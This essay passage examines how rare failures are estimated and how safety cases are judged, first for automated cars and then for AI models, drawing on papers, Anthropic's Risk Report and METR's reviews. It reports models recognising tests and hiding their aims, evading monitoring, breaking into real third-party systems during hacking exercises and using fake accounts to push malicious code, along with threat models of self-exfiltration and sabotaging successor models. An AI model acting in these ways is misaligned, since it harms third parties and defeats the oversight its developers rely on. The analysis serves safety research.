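Zhao and colleagues discuss two ways to keep using some of the miles driven before a software update as evidence. Many automated cars have a separate, simpler safety system that can stop the car. If the overall risk depends mainly on that system and it stays the same, the risk may be roughly constant even as the driving software changes. Otherwise, the assessor can treat the risks before and after the update as two unknowns and state a belief about how they are related, for example that the new version is probably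 no worse. In both cases, the older miles count only as far as the assessor can justify the assumed relationship between the two risks.

Failure rates can also change with conditions. Suppose a car's camera system makes a dangerous mistake once per million miles in clear weather and once per 10,000 miles in heavy rain. In a city where 1% of the driving is in heavy rain, the overall rate is about two per million miles. If the same cars are moved to a city where the share is 20%, the rate rises to about 21 per million.

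Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose counting failures separately for each situation, such as a rainy, windy night, and weighting the results by how often each situation occurs. They tested this on software that recognises people and vehicles in road images, and found situations where the software performed poorly and gaps in the data that were not visible in a single overall rate. However, each count uses less data. Rain, wind and time of day, with two values each, already give eight situations. If these are equally common, the upper limit on the failure rate that a record with no failures supports is eight times higher for each situation. Engineers must also assume that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, which becomes harder to check as they divide the data more finely.

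### Adding prior belief to the miles

Assessors usually know something about a car before it reaches the road. In their 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues combine that knowledge with road miles using conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the worst result consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. In their example, a company aims to make its cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that the company has met this goal needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

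For an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars meet the company's goal, the worst prior puts that 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human death rate. The odds that the cars are safe enough are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the miles driven without a death only have to roughly double the odds. An assessor who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million such miles to multiply them by 171. Starting confidence reduces the required mileage only if it is above about 50%, where the assessor needs about 273 million miles, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure.

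In effect, the assessor who is 90% confident replaces about 200 million miles of driving with a belief that would take 27.5 billion miles to test. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on the safety system that can stop the car, which engineers can check more thoroughly than software that has learned to drive from data. Without a record of how safe similar systems proved to be, there is little reason to prefer 69 million miles to 476 million.

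The saving also disappears if somebody dies. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to cover failures, and assume that no car can have a death rate below 10^-15 per mile because a tyre or an engine can always fail. By their formula, the 90% assessor would need about 1.6 billion miles in total with only one death, compared with about 435 million by the conventional calculation. As in the earlier cases with a failure, the worst prior places the assessor's favourable belief at the lowest rate allowed, here 10^-15. A death is so unlikely at that rate that it counts very heavily against the belief.

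### Forecasting language models from smaller tests

Developers may test a language model on a few thousand queries before it answers billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the test to the deployment, much as engineers might estimate the risk of accidents from near misses.

One measure of a query's severity is its "elicitation probability", the chance that the model responds to it with a given harmful behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000, that request has an elicitation probability of 0.0001. A refusal of this request looks the same as a refusal of one with a probability of 10^-8, but this request is 10,000 times as likely to produce the harmful behaviour.

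Jones and colleagues convert each of the ten highest elicitation probabilities p in the test to a score, −log(−log p). If the scores follow one of the patterns from extreme value theory, the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. For example, if the highest probability is about 10^-8 among 100 queries and 10^-4 among 1,000, the exponent has halved, and it should halve again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then 10^-2 for 10,000 queries and 10^-1 for 100,000.

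The paper compares this with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores. A bell curve that agrees with the straight line at 100 and 1,000 queries gives about 4% at 100,000, where the straight line gives 10%. The gap is much wider when the developer estimates how often a query would produce the harmful behaviour more than half the time. The straight line gives about one query in 5.4 million, and the bell curve one in 700 million.

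The experiments showed the same pattern. In one set, Jones and colleagues tried to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances from several versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results of up to 90,000, then ran the larger number to check the forecasts.

| Average error, in powers of ten | Straight line | Bell curve |
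|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance that at least one response has the behaviour, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, so even the better forecasts were often rough. They were within a factor of ten of the highest probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while the bell curve's forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The straight line also gave more accurate forecasts of whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, though such answers may not match what the model does in practice.

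These results are better evidence than most extrapolations have, because the researchers could check them, but only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think this needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. That seems optimistic, since the line is based on ten points, and the bell curve would look reasonable to someone who had only the small test's results.

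They also assume that the queries in deployment resemble those in the test. People who want to misuse a model change their approach when one fails, so the most dangerous queries may come from a distribution that nobody sampled. (Some models may also behave differently if they recognise a test.)

### Calculating from inside the network

A developer can read every number in a neural network, whereas a driver or a road can't be inspected so completely. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation in the United States, examined whether this access helps with rare outputs. They used three small language models and random text from eight sources, such as fragments of computer code. For each source, they picked words or parts of words that the model would choose next with a probability between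 10^-9 and 10^-5.

Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few to expect even one of the rare outputs from ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton ran the models about 4.3 billion times to find the true probabilities.

One group of methods uses importance sampling, searching for text that makes the rare output more likely and then reweighting the results. The other group uses activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Its main method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to include some that produce very rare outputs. But the method works only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

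Both groups of methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton were still interested in the second group because importance sampling requires finding an input that causes the failure, which may be impossible for the rarest failures.

The comparison also gave the methods an advantage they wouldn't have in real use. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted using the true probabilities, which a developer who needs the method doesn't have. They did this partly because many estimates were exactly zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) dropped this adjustment and scored the zeros as they were. They also added a version of splitting that works on activations.

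Splitting was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the method that recombines activations could do better, because its estimates tend to be too high. Wu and Hilton's original scoring rule penalizes underestimates much more, with a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Splitting relies on an untested assumption of its own. It explores activations that are plausible under a fitted curve, but real activations may follow a different curve in the tail.

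The Alignment Research Center's larger aim is to predict a network's behavior from its structure instead of by sampling. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example in which a catastrophe happens only if three independent events coincide, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives 10^-18. Direct sampling would take about 10^18 runs.

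Multiplying the probabilities of the three events to get 10^-18 assumes that the events are independent. That assumption did not hold in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where separately written programs failed together more often than independence predicts. If the first event has a probability of 10^-6 and causes the other two once in a thousand times, the probability of all three is about 10^-9, a billion times higher. Three million samples would contain only about three cases of the first event, too few to reveal the connection. ARC hopes to establish independence by analysing the network instead of assuming it, so the estimate is only as reliable as that analysis.

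ARC's strongest result so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple networks with random weights and random inputs. They calculated the average of the activations in each layer, their correlations and some more complicated statistics, and used these to calculate the same statistics for the next layer, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

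The advantage was greatest for rare outputs. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, ordinary sampling is useless for probabilities much below 1 in 5,695, but the new method had a typical error below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, or about two in a million. Its advantage over sampling shrank as networks got deeper, from a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers to between 10 and 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

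In 2026 ARC started a public contest to improve on these methods. The task was to estimate a random network's average output, which is easier than estimating the probability of a rare output. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), compiles the published entries. On networks with 32 layers, one entry that used no sampling had 77% less error than a version of ARC's method, but still about eight times the error of a carefully structured form of sampling.

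Trained networks are even harder, because training creates patterns that the current calculations don't account for. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes the problem as challenging "even for tiny models". ARC's methods also need a mathematical description of the inputs. The random networks received random numbers from a known distribution, but nobody has such a description of what people will type into a chatbot.

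## Whether the reasoning holds for advanced AI models

Nobody can yet calculate from a trained language model's weights how often it will do something dangerous. As with a new aircraft, the people who approve a new model have to rely on tests and on what they know about similar systems, but they know much less about those systems. Airlines have flown jets with software built to the same family of standards for about thirty years, and the world's power reactors have run for well over 15,000 reactor-years. The most capable AI models have usually been in use for weeks or months.

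Engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will break, but no accepted theory predicts how an AI model will behave in a situation unlike its training. Developers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well on the training tasks, rather than writing its behaviour line by line.

The limited experience with AI models goes out of date quickly. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, finished reviewing the risks of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in March. By June, METR (2026) had tested a more capable successor, Claude Mythos 5, and by mid-July Anthropic had a slightly more capable unreleased model. If assessors restarted the count of failure-free use with each new model, as engineers do after repairing safety software, no model would build up much of a record.

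### Tests that a model can recognise

A reactor's software can't distinguish a test from an emergency, but a language model may detect from a task's content that it looks artificial. If the model behaves better when it detects this, the tests are not a representative sample of its behavior in real use.

Suppose a model does something harmful on 1% of real tasks, but never on a task it recognises as a test.

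| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance of 300 clean tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing the harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 300 |
| 90% | 74% | 3,000 |
| 99% | 97% | 30,000 |
| All | 100% | No number is enough |

An assessor who applied the rule of three to 300 clean tests would conclude in every row that the harm occurs on at most 1% of tasks. That reasoning is sound only in the first row, and the assessor usually doesn't know which row applies.

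It also matters which models recognise tests. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a model has no dangerous aims, and that a model without such aims always passes. If a model with dangerous aims had a 10% chance of passing, a pass would raise confidence to 99.5%. If it had a 90% chance, because it would usually recognise the test and hide its aims, a pass would raise confidence only to 95.5%. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, similarly argues that recognising tests undermines the results far more if the model is dangerous.

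METR's main disagreement with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 concerned the alignment assessment, a set of tests for behaviour that the developers would reject. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

A later case shows how hard it is to interpret an improvement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that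 the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised the test. Repeating the same test can't settle this, since the models would do well in either case. Someone would have to vary how artificial the test looks, or examine what the models do in ordinary work.

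A model may behave worse when it thinks a situation isn't real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. A model might attack a system when it thinks it is in an exercise but leave the same system alone in real use, so test results can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

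Real use avoids the problem of artificial tests. METR would have been less confident in its verdict on Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. But such a record is not available before release, and it helps only if somebody notices the incidents. One of the four break-ins involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the set that contained this break-in. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other cases as serious.

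METR's statement about public use was still accurate, because the January break-in happened in a test before release. But the episode shows that there can be "no known incidents" because nobody has looked in the right place.

### A claim that a model cannot help attackers

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues applied Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, to an AI model. Their top-level claim is that deploying the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They support it by arguing that the model is not capable of causing the harm, which is called an inability argument. Other safety cases start from the premise that the model could cause the harm, and rest on the claim that safeguards would contain the model or that its developers can trust it not to misuse its abilities.

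The inability argument has two main subclaims. The first is that, in any realistic setting, the model would not help attackers who use conventional methods, even with its safeguards removed. The second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Both depend on further claims, some of which require a judgment about the future for which nobody has failure records.

Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method to get probabilities for such judgments. In the original method, experts give separate estimates, see each other's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues used language models instead of experts. They argue that the results are easier to reproduce than a human panel's, and that the reasoning behind each estimate can be easier to inspect.

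Those advantages matter when a developer is assessing its own product, but a panel can give the same wrong answer every time. Language models have probably learned from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Agreement among five models may be little better evidence than the opinion of one. Assessors could score the panel on questions with known answers, as Roger Cooke does with human experts, though a good score would not show that the panel can foresee how criminals will use a new model.

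In one part of the argument, the confidences in three steps are 48%, 81% and 56%. Their product is 21.8%. The doubts about the three steps add up to 115%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives no confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby later judged that multiplying the confidences in the steps gives the exact figure here, because the claim depends on every step and Barrett and colleagues describe the steps as independent. Averaging the confidences, which Bloomfield and Rushby prefer in other cases, would give about 62%, more than the confidence in the weakest step.

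It is less clear whether the steps are independent. If testers did not know how to get the best performance out of a model, for example, they might underestimate its abilities in several parts of the argument at once. Without independence, the three numbers are consistent with any result from zero to 48%.

The subclaims are much stronger than the top claim, so a low figure such as 21.8% or 48% doesn't mean that the model is probably dangerous. If a model helped a few attackers save an hour, the first subclaim would be false, but most people would probably still call the risk acceptable. The 21.8% is therefore better understood as a lower limit on confidence in the top claim, as are the other products that leave out what happens when a supporting claim fails.

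Barrett and colleagues also calculated that raising overall confidence to 95% for a fragment of the argument with seven components would require 99.3% confidence in each. With 95% in each, overall confidence would be about 70%. They expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach for judgments about the future, and harder still to maintain across a complete safety case.

They still found numerical estimates useful, because producing them made people look for the largest doubts, which led to a better safety case. They also suggest supporting a claim with several different arguments, or making a weaker claim that includes a probability, such as a limit on the chance of damage above a stated amount. But they leave open whether any realistic method could reach the confidence that the most serious harms would require.

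Their comparison of confidence in a safety claim to the record of a weather forecaster, whose predictions of sunshine come true 19 times out of 20, suggests why this is difficult. The forecaster learns the next day whether each prediction was right, but a developer has made only a few such claims and may never find out whether criminals used its model. Advanced AI models also have no accepted equivalent of DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, to specify how much checking is enough.

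### How long an inability claim lasts

An inability claim can be true when a developer makes it and false for the next model. In June, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved.

These were software tasks, not cyberattacks, but a claim that a model can't carry out one has the same weakness. A developer who bases that claim on the model's failure in tests needs a new argument as soon as a later model succeeds.

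Writing an assurance case is feasible, since an earlier section estimates that a typical one takes hundreds of hours at most to assess. Gathering the evidence is harder, because a clean service record takes time to build up and the earlier model's failures are no longer evidence about the current one. This difficulty is greatest near the point where a model first becomes capable, because small improvements can then turn consistent failure into consistent success.

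### What Anthropic means by "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, makes a broader claim about catastrophic harm from misalignment. Misalignment here means behaviour that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find unethical or clearly objectionable, or that conflicts with the principles Anthropic set for the model. The report rates the risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July as "low". The rating in February had been "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

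Anthropic considers eight ways in which a model with access to important systems could do lasting damage. For example, it might plant flaws in code to help a later model, corrupt the data used to train its successors, or copy itself to computers outside the company's control. Anthropic then divides misalignment into different kinds and breaks down the expected harm from each:

probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm that nobody prevents.

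This resembles the scenario method, except that the inputs are words. "Pervasive" misalignment would appear in such a wide range of situations that training or tests should reveal it, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears only in circumstances so narrow that training and tests could miss it.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's assessment | Would safeguards limit catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
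| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Anthropic also claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", that its list of threats is sufficient, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. It states these claims and the overall rating in words rather than numbers.

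Readers can turn the same words into very different numbers. For the second row of the table, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 0.5% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70%. The chance that such misalignment exists and safeguards fail is then 0.15%. Another reader might choose 5% and 55%, which gives 2.25%, fifteen times as much. Both figures still need multiplying by the chance that the misalignment would lead to a catastrophe. Similarly, the change from "very low" to "low" shows that Anthropic either thinks the risk has grown or has become less certain about it, but not by how much.

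Most of the remaining doubt concerns four limitations that Anthropic lists. Models might be better at evading oversight, and might recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Relevant abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

The first of these claims affects nearly everything else. Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean, roughly, the ability to plan and carry out misconduct without leaving signs that its monitoring would catch. Its evidence that this ability is limited is that the models do poorly when they have to reason without showing their work or disguise what they are doing. If the claim is wrong, a lack of observed misconduct is much weaker evidence of safety, and several of the other claims also fail. thezvi notes that Anthropic concedes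 this.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the models lack strong covert capabilities, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% if that is right and 5% if it is wrong. The total chance is about 0.6%, and more than four fifths of it comes from the case where the assessor is wrong. Further evidence about known misalignment would hardly change the result.

thezvi also objects to the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists, the tests and monitoring that should have revealed it have already failed, so nobody should expect them to work well afterwards. This is a good objection, because the last factor in the calculation has to be the share of harm prevented in the cases where the first has gone wrong. Safeguards that don't depend on detection, such as limits on what a model can access, might still help.

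Anthropic says its claims support a rating of "very low" for the threats it covers, but it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. The higher rating serves the same purpose as the margins that rocket analysts add for hazards they may have missed. thezvi agrees with the adjustment but doubts that the list of threats is sufficient, because eight known problems may not be representative of the one that nobody expects. Aviation and nuclear analysts face the same objection, but they have some records of what earlier lists left out.

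### What METR accepted and on what grounds

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low. But they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training.

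They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

These two judgments are compatible. Someone can believe that a person is incapable of robbing a bank and still not know whether that person is honest. The second judgment is more serious for the method, because a report of low risk is weak evidence if the procedure would probably have given the same answer when the risk was high.

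Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and they say they changed no conclusions in response to its comments. Like Anthropic, they gave their overall verdict in words. Even a rough numerical range, such as "between 0.1% and 2%", would have let readers see whether the two organisations agree on the size of the risk or are using the same word for different estimates.

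Because METR relies on the models' limited capabilities, the misalignment claim becomes another inability claim, and like the others it will not hold for long as models improve. METR had also relied partly on what the models could not do when it agreed with Anthropic a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

The limits are also hard to measure. METR had hoped its June tests of Mythos 5 would quickly set an upper bound on the model's abilities, but it would have needed more hard tasks to do so. It still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR based that judgment on past trends, some information from Anthropic, and weaknesses it had seen, such as poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

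In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined how much the models could speed up AI research, this time with extensive access to private data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, METR's main reason for confidence was already weakening when it published its review of misalignment.

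### Whether such cases can justify high confidence

Supporters of safety cases for AI point to their long use elsewhere. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, and regulators in aviation, rail and other industries have since adopted similar methods. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute researches them. Because a safety case can take any form that suits the system, a developer can write one without waiting for an agreed standard. The developer must also explain why a model is safe, instead of leaving critics to prove that it isn't.

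Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies will produce high-assurance safety cases for powerful models if progress stays fast. He also worries that a team that has to argue for a conclusion may stop looking for reasons to reject it, so he would rather have developers focus on collecting evidence.

Some published examples support this worry. thezvi complains that Anthropic concedes versions of several of his objections in its report without changing its conclusions. But he could make specific objections, such as the one about undetected misalignment, only because Anthropic had set out its claims separately instead of publishing just the word "low".

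In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to focus on checking safety cases. In her view, the claims AI companies make are too general to verify or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other researchers can judge it instead of trusting the evaluator's conclusion.

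This seems right about the order of work, since an assessor can't get from a weak set of tests to high confidence by arranging the results more carefully. But the two approaches are easy to combine. Cotra's investigators need to decide what to investigate, and they could reasonably start with a list of claims and the doubts about each.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper from the field of safety assurance, supports safety cases but argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name without much of the practice. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is retired. They list the hazards, decide how to reduce each one and record why the remaining risk is acceptable. AI researchers mostly write the case for a finished model, just before release.

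They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in its tests. Testing is one of many checks on those decisions. They fear that a safety case written at the end of development becomes "paper safety", a document that confirms what the company had already decided to do.

They also criticize the structure of some of the arguments. The template that Barrett and colleagues used links evidence directly to the subclaim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, without explaining why that evidence is enough. Readers most need an explanation at this step, because a test built from known attacks may reveal little about unknown ones.

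They argue that Greenblatt's criticism applies to safety cases done badly, since the purpose of a good one is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. This answers his point about collecting evidence but not his doubt that companies will do the work in time. A developer that releases a new model every few months has less time for this work than a manufacturer that spends years on an aircraft.

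Feakins and colleagues' advice would help most where developers know which decisions reduce a hazard. For example, a company that removes material about dangerous pathogens from the training data can test whether the model has less knowledge of them. The advice is harder to follow for deception. An aircraft designer who adds a second hydraulic system knows why this makes the aircraft safer, but researchers do not yet know how far present training methods reward models for deceiving people. Until they do, a complete record of careful training decisions would show that the developers were diligent, but it would give an assessor little reason to put the chance that the model is deceptive at 1% instead of 10%.
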